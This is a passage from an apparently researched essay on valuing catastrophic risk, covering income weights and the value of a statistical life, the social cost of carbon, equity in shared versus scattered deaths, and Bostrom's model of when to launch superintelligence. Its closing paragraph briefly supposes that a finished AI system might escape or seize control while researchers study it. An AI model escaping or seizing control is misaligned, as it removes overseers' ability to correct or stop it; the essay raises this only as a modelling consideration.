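If the government applies the average VSL to everyone, as American agencies do, each life in the example is valued at $9.72 million and the policy's benefit is counted as $972 per person. The table gives the break-even cost for each paying person. The last column weights the costs but leaves the value of every life at $9.72 million.

| Who pays | No weights | Weights, individual VSLs | Weights, one VSL | Weights on costs only, one VSL |
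|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to consumption | 1.8% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Everyone, equally | $972 | $605 | $972 | $549 |
| Only the rich | $4,860 | $20,200 | $32,500 | $18,300 |
| Only the poor | $1,215 | $623 | $1,002 | $566 |

Without weights, switching to a single VSL for everyone makes no difference here, because the policy protects everyone equally and the average benefit stays at $972. If a policy protected only the poor, the switch would raise their benefit from $540 to $972 each.

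Using a single VSL for everyone implicitly weights people by income. It multiplies what a rich person would pay by 0.36 and what a poor person would pay by 1.8, the same as distributional weights with η = 1. Bressler and Heal point out that American practice therefore weights deaths but not other costs and benefits. Adding explicit weights to a single VSL adjusts for poverty twice. The $540 a poor person would pay becomes $972 under the single VSL, then $2,087 after the explicit weights. Ferranna and colleagues avoid this by replacing the average VSL with individual ones before applying weights.

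The last column assumes that survival adds the same amount of wellbeing to every life, rich or poor. Adler and colleagues find this assumption reasonable, and under it a utilitarian values everyone's survival equally. They reject another proposal, to give each person a fixed weight chosen to make all lives count the same, because a society's score could then change if two people swapped incomes and risks, even though the society would be just as good as before.

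The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose argument Bressler and Heal discuss, objects to using a single VSL when people must pay for their own protection. With an equal levy of $900, the example passes the test, but each poor person pays $360 more than the protection is worth to them. They might prefer to spend the money on food or medical care. Sunstein thinks forcing this exchange on them harms their welfare and disrespects their choices.

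His objection is much weaker when the people protected don't pay for the protection. Bressler and Heal imagine a factory whose pollution would kill people in a poor neighbourhood that gets nothing from its products. The residents' VSL is $5 million, but the government uses $11 million, and the higher figure stops the factory from being built. The residents are better off and have paid nothing. An analyst therefore has to know who pays before deciding whether a single VSL helps or harms poor people.

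### Who would pay for safer AI

Public spending on safety is the easier case. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $1,200 per American and lowers each person's risk of death by about 5.5 in 10,000. If the value of a statistical life is 180 times a person's consumption, and discounting halves the benefit as in their cautious calculation, the package is worth its cost to anyone who consumes more than about $24,000 a year. Everyone in the two-group example would gain, even if all paid the same levy. Welfare weights would change whether the package is worth funding only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by between about 0.045 and 0.072 percentage points, instead of the 0.1 that Shulman and Thornley assume. If the reduction were smaller than that, the costs would exceed the benefits with or without weights.

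Slower AI development is harder to assess because the cost falls on whoever would have gained from a faster pace. If the gains would have been mostly profits, shareholders bear most of the cost. They are probably richer than average, so this case resembles the row in which only the rich pay, and welfare weights strengthen the argument for delay. If AI would have raised everyone's consumption by the same percentage, the costs are proportional to consumption and the weights matter little. If it would have provided cheap services worth the same number of dollars to everyone, delay is like charging everyone the same amount, and the weights count against delay.

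Medical advances need separate analysis because they affect survival directly. Suppose a delay raises everyone's chance of dying from disease by 1 in 20,000 and lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. Everyone is then more likely to survive, and neither VSL nor income weights affect the verdict. But diseases do not threaten everyone equally. A patient whose chance of dying rises by 1 in 100 while waiting for a cure loses far more than they gain from the lower risk of extinction, and a population average would hide that loss.

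The published growth models don't test these assumptions about who receives the benefits of AI. In Jones's models, one average person pays for safety and receives all the growth. Owners of AI companies might keep most of the value, or competition might pass it on to customers. Some workers might gain from a delay that let them keep their jobs longer. Each possibility implies different weights on the cost of going slower.

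Extinction would kill everyone, but smaller catastrophes could affect people much less equally. An AI-assisted pandemic might kill a larger share of people who can't work from home or reach a hospital. If so, welfare weights would raise the value of preventing it. This unequal death toll is also an assumption, because the expert surveys cover how likely such events are but not how the deaths would be distributed by income.

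### The social cost of carbon

Climate economists have estimated where the harm from emissions would fall. They use the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In December 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency set it at $190, more than three times the previous official figure. Kemp and Van Doren (2025), in *How Should We Value the Future?*, report that President Trump later signed an order directing US agencies to stop considering it.

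Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) calculated how distributional weights would change the social cost of carbon. They weighted each country's damage by its income per head relative to the median American income. With η at 1.4, the value American officials had recommended, a dollar of damage in a country with a third of that median income counts as almost $5. The weights made the social cost of carbon nearly eight times as high.

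The increase depends heavily on η. Values between 1 and 1.5 multiplied the figure by roughly 4 to 10, and a value of 2 multiplied it by more than 25. These ratios isolate the effect of the weights. A higher η also makes economists discount future damage more, because they expect future people to be richer. As η rises from zero, the weighted social cost of carbon first falls because this discounting has the stronger effect, then rises as the weight on poor countries outweighs it. With η at 1.4, Prest and colleagues obtained between $400 and more than $1,300, depending on how much they discounted future wellbeing simply for being in the future.

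In *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, Bressler (2025) looked more closely at deaths, which account for most of the damage in the latest models. He estimated that every 7,309 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about what 5.7 average Americans emit in their lifetimes, cause one early death by 2300. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries suffer 83% of the deaths, while Europe and the Western Hemisphere suffer 2% each. He got four very different results from the same deaths in the same places.

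| How lives and money count | Social cost of carbon in 2025, $ per tonne |
|---|---|
| Lives in proportion to national income, money unweighted | 237 |
| All lives equally, money unweighted | 380 |
| Income weights on everything | 3,567 |
| Prioritarian weights on everything | 11,839 |

The highest figure is 50 times the lowest. By comparison, Bressler found that replacing William Nordhaus's discounting assumptions with Nicholas Stern's raises the figure only fourfold, even though the choice between them is the best-known dispute in climate economics. Yet Zito Guerriero and colleagues describe a fall in the share of studies that use weighting, from almost 40% of those published between 2000 and 2005 to fewer than 5% of those published between 2020 and 2025.

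#### Whose dollar is the unit

Part of the 50-fold range comes from a change of units. The first two figures are in ordinary dollars, but the weighted ones are based on what a dollar is worth to an average American. A figure of $3,567 means a tonne of emissions harms wellbeing as much as taking $3,567 from that person. The figure would be smaller if the reference person were poorer, because losing a dollar would hurt them more.

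Prest and colleagues used the median American as their reference. If they had used someone with a tenth of that income, every weight would be about 25 times smaller with η at 1.4. The weighted estimate would fall from $1,300 to $52, below the unweighted $190. But the costs of cutting emissions would need the same conversion. If the median American pays $100 to avoid a tonne, that cost would become $4, so benefits would be 13 times costs whichever reference is used.

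Analysts can reach the wrong conclusion if they mix the two units. A government might calculate the damage using a poor person as the reference and compare the resulting $52 with an unweighted cost of $100. It would then reject a measure that passes easily when damage and cost are in the same unit. The opposite mistake is to compare the $1,300 with unweighted costs that fall on people much poorer than the median American.

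#### The value of a life in different countries

The first row of the table implies that one death in Ireland counts as much as 76 in Niger, according to Bressler's figures as Zito Guerriero and colleagues report them. Governments have rejected this kind of valuation before. In 1995, a draft chapter of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued a death in a rich country at ten times a death in a poor one. India's environment minister called the approach "absurd and discriminatory", and the governments reviewing the report refused to endorse it.

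Bressler and Heal explain why the usual defence of such valuations is weaker across borders. Within one country, people may share the costs and benefits of a rule, or the tax system may compensate those who lose. But Americans who burn fossil fuels get all the energy and bear only a small part of the damage, and no world government taxes them to compensate people in Niger for deaths several decades later.

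A policy may fail even the theoretical test of whether its winners could compensate its losers. Economists usually adjust the social cost of carbon for differences in local prices, since a dollar buys more in a poor country. Bressler and Heal show that a policy can pass this test in adjusted dollars even if the winners could not afford to compensate the losers at market exchange rates.

Weights on foreign damage matter only if a government counts that damage. Prest and colleagues note that either leaving foreign damage out or including it without weights can by itself change the social cost of carbon by a factor of ten.

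### A risk to people in every country

Bressler and Heal expected the carbon debate to set a precedent for other dangers that cross borders, such as leaks from laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. Safety rules for these laboratories slightly reduce the chance of a leak that could kill people worldwide, and the value of the rules depends greatly on how much weight the United States gives to foreign deaths. That weight also matters when valuing AI safety rules.

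The table applies the method to a 1-in-10,000 reduction in extinction risk. The incomes are Ferranna and colleagues' averages for each group of countries, in dollars adjusted for local prices. VSL is again assumed to be 180 times income. The last two columns use a person with the average income of a high-income country as the reference.

| Country group | Income per head | Unweighted value per person | Weighted, η = 1 | Weighted, η = 1.3 |
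|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | $1,900 | $34 | $931 | $2,510 |
| Lower-middle income | $7,400 | $133 | $931 | $1,670 |
| Upper-middle income | $17,400 | $313 | $931 | $1,290 |
| High income | $51,700 | $931 | $931 | $931 |

Without weights, protecting a person in a high-income country is worth 27 times as much as protecting one in a low-income country. With η at 1, protecting each person has the same value. The ranking reverses in the last column because, as in the two-group example, η is higher than the rate at which VSL rises with income.

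Counting the rest of the world also lowers the break-even probability. If each life counts as $10 million, the probability for $100 billion of spending is about 1 in 34,000 counting only Americans and about 1 in 820,000 counting everyone, because Americans are about 4% of the people protected. If VSL is proportional to national income, the worldwide figure is roughly 1 in 140,000, because the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. A government that cares only about its own citizens would ignore both lower figures, but they would matter to countries deciding whether to share the cost.

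Slowing AI worldwide would differ from cutting American emissions because poor countries might also pay for it. Suppose the slowdown costs people in high-income countries 1% of a year's income and people in low-income countries 3%, perhaps because AI would have helped poor countries catch up. These percentages are invented. Everyone also gets the cut in risk from the table. Overall, a person in a high-income country gains $414 and a person in a low-income country loses $23. If there are equal numbers of both, total gains exceed total losses when the dollars are unweighted, so the policy passes. With η at 1.3, the poorer person's loss counts as about $1,670, far more than the richer person's gain, so the policy fails.

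If AI's benefits would never have reached low-income countries, people there would lose nothing from the slowdown, and the case for it under welfare weights would be strong. The companies and countries that develop AI would then resemble carbon emitters, because they would keep the benefits while others shared the risk. If the benefits would have reached low-income countries, a slowdown chosen by rich countries looks more like Sunstein's forced exchange, because people in poorer countries might have preferred to take the risk, as poorer people would in Jones's first growth model when η is 2.

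## Many deaths at once or the same number spread out

A 1% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 1% of the population have the same expected number of deaths, so they have the same monetary cost when calculated with the value of a statistical life. Many people feel that the risk to everyone is worse. But a concern for equality, which is one reason to give more weight to people who are badly off, can lead to the opposite view, because when everyone dies, nobody ends up worse off than anyone else.

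### Three gambles

A society of two people, the setting of Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, is large enough to show the disagreement. Suppose that survival is worth 1 to each person and death is worth 0. Ann and Bob face one of three gambles, each with one expected death:

- In A, a coin decides which of them dies.
- In B, a coin decides whether both die or neither does.
- In C, Ann dies and Bob lives.

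Ex ante equity means that people have equal chances before the coin lands, and ex post equity means that they fare equally afterwards. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, connect ex ante equity with the fairness of the process and ex post equity with the deaths themselves. B has both kinds of equity and C has neither. A has only ex ante equity, because it gives Ann and Bob equal chances but unequal results.

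The table ranks the gambles by four rules, using a square root wherever a rule needs a curve that flattens out. "Expected total" is the utilitarian rule, and "ex ante priority" is prioritarianism applied to people's expected wellbeing. The "large-toll penalty" adds up the wellbeing in each outcome, takes the square root of the total, and averages the results across outcomes.

The remaining rule comes from Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*. For each outcome, it finds the equally distributed equivalent, which is the level of wellbeing that would be just as good if everyone had it. It then averages those levels over the outcomes:

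W = E[ g⁻¹( (1/n) Σ g(uᵢ) ) ].

If one of the two people dies, the average of √1 and √0 is 0.5, and squaring it gives an equivalent of 0.25. If both live, the equivalent is 1, and if both die, it is 0, so B averages 0.5.

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 1 | 1 | 1 | All equal |
| Ex ante priority | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | A and B above C |
| Fleurbaey's rule | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | B above A and C |
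| Large-toll penalty | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | A and C above B |

Scores are comparable only within a row. Adler and colleagues show that unweighted cost-benefit analysis and simple ex post priority, the version of prioritarianism that uses actual wellbeing, also rank A and B equally.

### Fair chances and consistency

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to rules that treat A and C alike. His example was a prize that can go to only one of two people, Ann or Bob. A utilitarian sees no difference between giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. Of the four rules, only ex ante priority ranks the coin toss higher.

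Agreeing with Diamond in this way can lead the planner to choose an option knowing that its result will be worse than the alternative by the planner's own standard. Suppose that in C Ann lives a few weeks longer before she dies, which is worth 0.05. Under ex ante priority, C now scores 1 + √0.05, or 1.22, which is still below A's 1.41, so the planner chooses A. But once the coin in A has landed, one person has 1 and the other has 0. Under the same rule that outcome scores 1, which is below C's 1.22 whichever way the coin falls.

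Fleurbaey's 2009 working paper of the same title makes this point with climate change. Suppose warming is equally likely to help high latitudes and hurt low ones, or to do the reverse. Without warming, wellbeing is 2 everywhere. With warming, it is 4 in one region and 0 in the other, so each region's expected wellbeing is still 2. Ex ante priority therefore treats the warming as harmless, although it is certain to reduce one region's wellbeing to 0.

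Tossing a coin also raises a puzzle, because if a fair chance was worth having before the coin landed, the loser can ask for another toss, and then another. Defenders of the toss reply that a planner may take the past into account, and that someone who has already had a fair chance has no claim to a second one.

The philosopher John Broome answers Diamond by counting fairness as part of wellbeing. Losing a fair lottery is then less bad than never having had a chance. If a fair chance is worth 0.05 to the person who dies, A's value under Fleurbaey's rule rises from 0.25 to 0.37, above C's. The chances in B are also fair, so its value rises to 0.525. This satisfies Diamond without the inconsistency, but A remains well below B.

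### Unanimous preferences

A rule should also rank options as people do when they all agree. Suppose Ann and Bob could each have a wellbeing of 0.4 for certain. Both would rather take B, which gives each 0.5 on average. They end up equally well off whatever happens in B, so inequality is no reason to stop them. Yet the large-toll penalty scores B at 0.71 and the certain option at 0.89. Simple ex post priority also favors the certain option, by 1.26 to 1. Both rules make the planner more cautious than the people taking the risk.

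Fleurbaey's rule accepts B because B scores 0.5, which is more than 0.4. But the rule rejects A even if Ann and Bob choose it. Each of them also expects 0.5 from A, but A scores only 0.25 under the rule.

| Rule | Never ranks a policy higher when its outcome is sure to be worse | Follows unanimous preferences when everyone shares one fate | Always follows unanimous preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
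| Expected total | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ex ante priority | No | Yes | Yes |
| Simple ex post priority | Yes | No | No |
| Fleurbaey's rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large-toll penalty | Yes | No | No |

Expected total passes every test, but it ignores how wellbeing is distributed. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that this is unavoidable if society maximises the expected value of some measure of social welfare and always follows people's expected utilities when they agree on which option is better. Under those conditions, the measure must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

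Fleurbaey gives up part of the unanimity requirement and argues that the loss is small. Ann and Bob both like A only because they don't know how the coin will land. One of them is certain to die, and that person would take the 0.4 if he or she knew. An observer who doesn't know the victim's name still knows that there will be one victim and one survivor, which is enough for an impartial judgement. In B the observer has no such knowledge, and so has no reason to overrule Ann and Bob.

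This seems right for A, where the planner can predict the pattern of winners and losers exactly. It is less convincing when the planner knows little more than the people taking the risk. Fleurbaey therefore also describes rules that weight people by their rank in each outcome. With two-thirds of the weight on the worse-off person, A scores 0.33 and B scores 0.5. These rules follow unanimous preferences whenever a risk leaves everyone's rank unchanged, even if people are unequal.

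Unanimity counts for even less when people disagree about probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that a planner can respect preferences both ex ante and ex post only when everyone uses the same given probabilities. Two countries might both favour a race to build AI because each is 90% sure it will win. At least one of them is badly overconfident, so their agreement is poor evidence that the race is good for both.

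### Equal risks and large death tolls

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, found a conflict between sharing risks equally and avoiding catastrophes. Suppose that Ann dies with probability 0.5 + d and Bob with probability 0.5 − d, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that both die is then

(0.5 + d)(0.5 − d) = 0.25 − d²,

and the chance that neither dies is the same. When d is 0.5, Ann dies for certain and the gamble is C. As the planner makes the risks more equal, d falls to zero, and the chance of two deaths rises from nothing to 25%. A planner who looks only at the number of deaths and wants equal risks must therefore like gambling with the death toll. One who wants to avoid large death tolls must prefer unequal risks.

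The large-toll penalty illustrates the problem with the second attitude. Under this penalty, the independent, equal risks score 0.85 and C scores 1, so the planner would let a named person die to avoid a one in four chance of losing two people.

Keeney's result depends on people's risks being independent. Gamble A gives both people the same risk and never kills more than one of them, so it is both fair and free of catastrophe. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* criticises the original result because people's risks in real catastrophes depend on one another. It also works out when more equality and more correlation between two risks make a situation more catastrophic. In the extreme case of extinction, everyone's risk is already equal and perfectly correlated, so a planner cannot make the risks more equal.

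Fleurbaey compares the value of removing three hazards with the same expected number of deaths. In the two-person case, hazard A kills exactly one person, hazard B is equally likely to kill both or neither, and the third hazard is a pair of independent 50% risks, one to each person. If complete safety has a value of 1, removing A is worth 0.75, removing the independent risks is worth 0.625, and removing B is worth 0.5. Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that a hazard certain to kill someone should be the least acceptable. The chance that nobody dies is highest for B, at 50%, compared with 25% for the independent risks and zero for A. He admits that it is less intuitive to prefer a hazard that kills everybody if it kills at all. He thinks the discomfort comes from worrying about later generations, whose existence a real catastrophe might threaten.

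### What the public prefers

The evidence on whether people share this discomfort is old and mixed. A technical note from 1982, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, compared the certain loss of one unidentified life among N people with an independent 1/N risk of death for each person. In a large population, the independent risks carry about a 37% chance of no deaths and a 26% chance of two or more. Most respondents were averse to catastrophe and preferred the certain loss.

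The note describes this as choosing catastrophe aversion over equity, but the respondents may not have given up any equity. If nobody knows who will die, each person's risk is 1/N either way. The respondents chose between A and independent risks, and only a choice involving C would show whether they would accept unequal risks.

Later studies asked whether governments should pay more to prevent deaths that happen together. Adler and colleagues cite three, published between 1995 and 2010, which suggest that the public does not support a higher VSL for catastrophic risks. Two concerned transport safety. People do find a hazard more frightening when it could cause a catastrophe, and the rules of several government agencies penalise large accidents. But people may fear a plane crash more than car crashes that kill the same number in total, and still think each life deserves equal protection.

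ICSI's *Catastrophe aversion* notes that policy commentators sometimes call for more concern about catastrophes because of climate change and other existential threats. The transport studies are weak evidence either way about extinction. The victims' families, the rail company and the country all outlast a rail crash, so someone who would not pay extra to prevent one crash rather than the same number of deaths spread out could still pay a great deal extra to prevent human extinction.

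### From two people to a population

Fleurbaey's rule has a large effect in a big population too. With the square root, and everyone else's wellbeing at 1, the certain death of 1% of people lowers the score from 1 to 0.99², a loss of 0.0199. A 1% chance of extinction lowers it by 0.01, so the scattered deaths count almost twice as much. Because the rule raises the value of preventing deaths that leave survivors behind, a government that followed it with a fixed safety budget would move money from AI to roads and hospitals. The rule doesn't reduce the value of preventing extinction relative to a loss that everyone shares equally.

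The square root corresponds to an inequality aversion, α, of one half. When α is 0.8, scattered deaths count almost five times as much. The rule breaks down when α is 1 or above, because the equally distributed equivalent is then zero whenever anyone has zero wellbeing, which makes one certain death as bad as extinction.

That absurd result comes from scoring death as a life with no value. If a person who dies halfway through life has had half the wellbeing of a full life, scattered deaths count 1.4 times as much when α is 1 and twice as much when α is 2. The result depends on where zero is set, as it did in the growth models.

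Another difficulty is that Fleurbaey's rule can let people who are already dead affect how it scores a choice. Suppose Ann can exchange a certain welfare of 2 for an even chance of 4 or 0, while Bob, who may have died centuries ago, has 2 whatever she does. Ann is indifferent and Bob is unaffected, but the rule scores the exchange as a fall from 2 to 1.71 because Ann might end up above or below Bob. Fleurbaey proves that a consistent rule which always lets a group share a risk that affects nobody else must be a weighted version of expected total welfare.

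He replies that it is reasonable to worry about being worse off than one's ancestors, and compares this worry to sustainability. The planner could instead leave the dead out, but people die all the time, so the planner might judge the same plan differently next year. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) looks for versions of the rule that give the same answer with or without the dead. Apart from utilitarianism, only a special multiplicative form works, and only if individual utilities stay within certain limits.

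Including past people in the calculation can almost remove the surprising result. If there are ten past people for each living person, and each had a quarter of a living person's wellbeing, scattered deaths count only 1.09 times as much as a shared risk, instead of almost twice as much. Including past people adds so much inequality that the gap between today's victims and survivors hardly matters. The rule is hard to use in a budget because its answer depends so much on how well people lived in the past.

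### Weights that change with the risk

Income-based weights come from judgements about gains and losses that are certain. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (Whitmeyer, preprint, July 2026) shows that such judgements don't settle how to rank risks. In his framework, a planner can evaluate a risk using several sets of welfare weights and average the results, but choices without risk reveal only the average weights.

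One planner might give Ann and Bob half the weight each. Another might average a view that counts only Ann with a view that counts only Bob. They always agree when there is no risk. If both have the same moderate aversion to risk, the first planner scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.38, while the second scores both at 0.38. No risk-averse planner of this kind ranks B above A, because any weighted total varies at least as much in B as in A. The framework values risk-free outcomes by a plain weighted sum, so it leaves out the inequality aversion that makes Fleurbaey's rule rank B first.

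Weights might also depend on how badly off society is. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, start from hospital practice. Doctors normally give priority to the sickest patients, but in an emergency they try to save as many lives as possible. The simplest version of their rule scores a policy as

average / (1 + average − minimum),

where the average and minimum refer to patients' chances of survival. Suppose that two patients have chances of 40% and 60%, and that the only ventilator would raise either chance by half. Giving it to the weaker patient scores 0.60, and giving it to the stronger one scores 0.52. If a disaster cuts both starting chances to a quarter of their old level, the scores are 0.150 and 0.153, and the stronger patient gets the ventilator.

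A fixed α can't produce this switch, because its rankings stay the same when everyone's wellbeing is scaled up or down by the same factor. But Echenique and colleagues also describe the opposite rule, under which the worst-off gain priority as conditions get worse, and point to governments that moved school spending towards vulnerable pupils during crises. Both rules are mathematically possible, so whether a catastrophe should raise or lower the weight on the worst-off is an ethical question.

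### When nobody is left

Fleurbaey answers the worry about later generations by saying that his population already counts everyone who matters, including future people. But his model assumes those people will exist whatever happens, whereas extinction would prevent them from existing. A planner then has to decide whether it is a loss if they never exist.

Suppose Ann and Bob stand for the two halves of humanity. Someone who dies in the catastrophe has had a wellbeing of 0.5 by then, and a survivor ends up with 1. If either half survives, it rebuilds the population, and ten more people live later. Under A, half of humanity dies but the ten later people still live, while under B there is a 50% chance that they never exist.

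The total view adds up the wellbeing of everyone who lives. The average view divides that total by the number of people. The last row of the table applies Fleurbaey's rule, with the square root, to everyone who lives in each outcome.

| View | No future people: A | B | Future lives worth 1: A | B | Future lives worth 0.3: A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.5 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
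| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Fleurbaey's rule | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

If future lives are as good as full lives today, every view ranks A above B, so the surprising preference for shared catastrophe disappears. If future lives are much worse, the total view still favours A because it counts any life worth living as a gain. The average view favours A only if future lives have wellbeing above 0.5, the level for people who die early.

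The views also differ in how much the size of the future matters. If future lives are worth 1, B causes a loss of 5.5 units under the total view when there are ten future people and about 500 when there are a thousand. Under the average view, the loss is 0.25 in both cases. Under the total view, extinction can therefore outweigh almost anything, even if future lives would be barely worth living, as long as there would be enough of them. Jones avoids this by counting at most one future generation.

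Oddly, the average view can count extinction as an improvement when future people would have been glad to live but would have lowered the average. Averaging over everyone who has ever lived makes this less likely if past lives were mostly worse than future ones, but the result then depends again on the lives of people who are already dead.

A risk to people's existence also makes fairness, consistency and unanimity harder to reconcile. The 2021 version of *Universal social welfare orderings and risk* allows for risk about which future people exist and what they want, and proves that no ranking can meet even minimal versions of all three. In the published article, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2025) offer three ways to avoid this conflict. A planner can stop following people's preferences ex ante, stop maximising the expected value of social welfare, or compare people's wellbeing by their attitudes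 to risk even when there is no risk.

Extinction would also end things that outlast individuals, such as languages, sciences, religions and families. In A, the survivors can raise the victims' children and finish their work. If this matters to the people who die, dying in B is worse for them than dying in A. In the columns with no future people, Fleurbaey's rule ranks B below A once this difference exceeds about 4% of a full life's wellbeing for each victim.

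Someone might instead think that a culture has value apart from what it adds to anyone's life. A social welfare function that depends only on individual wellbeing leaves that value out. The planner would have to add a separate term that drops to zero only when everyone dies, and couldn't estimate its size from what people pay for airbags or safer trains.

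## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

A planner who counts only people alive today has less to lose from extinction, because they will all die anyway. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) starts from this view and asks when launching superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would be best for people alive today if it might either kill everyone or cure ageing. He compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. Waiting also does harm, because about 170,000 people die every day.

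Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view for this paper, which means he counts only the interests of people who already exist. He measures outcomes in years of life, and later in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). He puts no monetary value on life, so a year in good health counts the same for a rich person as for a poor one.

### A threshold in years of life

The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and half the population is older than 30 or so. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

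(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

If success gave people only 60 more years in place of 1,400, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. When the quality of life also changes, the general rule is

x < 1 − (q₀ · L₀) / (q₁ · L₁),

where L₀ and L₁ are the years people have left without and with superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of those years. If life after the launch is twice as good as life today, the thresholds rise to 98.6% and 67%.

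Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the figure holds only if the new medicine arrives at once and reaches everybody, and no other disaster follows. The formula also compares launching now only with never launching.

### How long to wait for a safer system

A planner who can choose the date has a reason to wait, because safety research may lower the risk. Bostrom lets the risk start at p₀ and fall at a steady rate r, while people die at a rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. With 40 years left now and 1,400 after success, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. Life expectancy for a launch at time t is

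E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the slope of E to zero gives a simple rule. The planner should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If research cuts the risk by 10% of its level each year, the break-even risk is 19%. At that level, another year of research would remove about 2 percentage points of risk. In the same year 2.5% of people would die, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the gain and the loss are equal. The rule depends only on the current risk, so a planner who repeats the calculation every year won't keep postponing the launch.

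The table shows the best delay for different starting risks, mostly as given in the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted online for comment.

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
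| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The 31 years in the top row comes from the formula. Bostrom's table has 14.3 years there, the same as in the cell beside it, which looks like a mistake.

Slow safety research favours an early launch because people die waiting for a small gain in safety. Very fast research also favours an early launch because it is soon finished. A planner facing a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year launches immediately. Critics of the paper find results like this hard to accept.

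### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

Bostrom next discounts future years at 3%, purely because they are in the future. This delays the launch because it reduces the value of the long lives that success would bring far more than the value of the years people can already expect. The discount rate adds to the death rate, so a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as 1/(1/1,400 + 0.03), or 33 years, while the 40 years people can expect now count as 18. The simple threshold for launching now or never drops from 97% to 44%, or from 33% to 15% if success brings a life expectancy of 60 years instead of 1,400. A life expectancy of a million years would raise the 44% only to 45%.

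He then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, which makes the planner launch earlier. But with a 3% discount rate and research that cuts the risk by 10% a year, the planner waits whenever the risk is above 34%, however good the future might be, because waiting makes people more likely to reach it.

A large enough gain in quality also reverses the effect of discounting, because an impatient planner wants the better life to begin sooner. With the same rate of research and no gain in quality, discounting lowers the risk at which the planner launches from 19% to 15%. If life becomes twice as good, discounting raises that risk from 19% to 25%.

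The third change makes each extra year worth less as a life gets longer. Bostrom values a total of x discounted QALYs in proportion to x^0.74, so doubling the total makes a life only 67% more valuable. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining QALYs and dying now. The change makes the planner more cautious and delays the launch. The exponent comes from health economists' studies of how people value lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether it holds for lives of several centuries. An alternative formula that caps the value of a longer life gives similar launch dates in most of his cases but much later ones when the possible gain is very large.

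The next table adds these changes one at a time, with research that cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| Model | Delay from 20% risk | From 50% | From 80% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 15% |
| Adding life twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 25% |
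| Adding diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

The delays differ by a few years at most, which supports Bostrom's claim that these refinements don't change the general picture. But in every version, the planner who starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone launches when that chance is still at least 15%.

### A pause once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to make moderate progress until the first system capable of superintelligence exists, then a burst of very fast progress as researchers study the real system and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow again as they run out of easy problems.

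In the model with a 3% discount rate and life twice as good, the stopping rule makes waiting worthwhile at risks above 3% when research is cutting the risk at a rate of 70% a year. That threshold rises to 12% at a rate of 25% a year, and to 37% at 5% a year. The planner therefore tends to wait while progress is fast and launch when it slows.

Suppose the fast rate lasts four months, the middle rate lasts for the rest of the first year, and the slow rate follows. If the risk is 20% when the system first exists, the best pause is about 10 months, and the risk at launch is 12%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is a year, and the risk at launch is 28%. If it starts at 80%, the best pause is a little over four years.

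If research goes fastest once the system exists, it can also be better to build the system sooner and spend more of the time studying it. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy depends heavily on this burst of progress, which Bostrom gives reasons to expect but does not measure. In the model, all of the risk from superintelligence comes at launch. If a finished system could escape or seize control while researchers were still studying it, hurrying to build one would be less attractive. Bostrom does consider a more dangerous world during the pause, and finds that doubling the ordinary death rate shortens the best pause somewhat.

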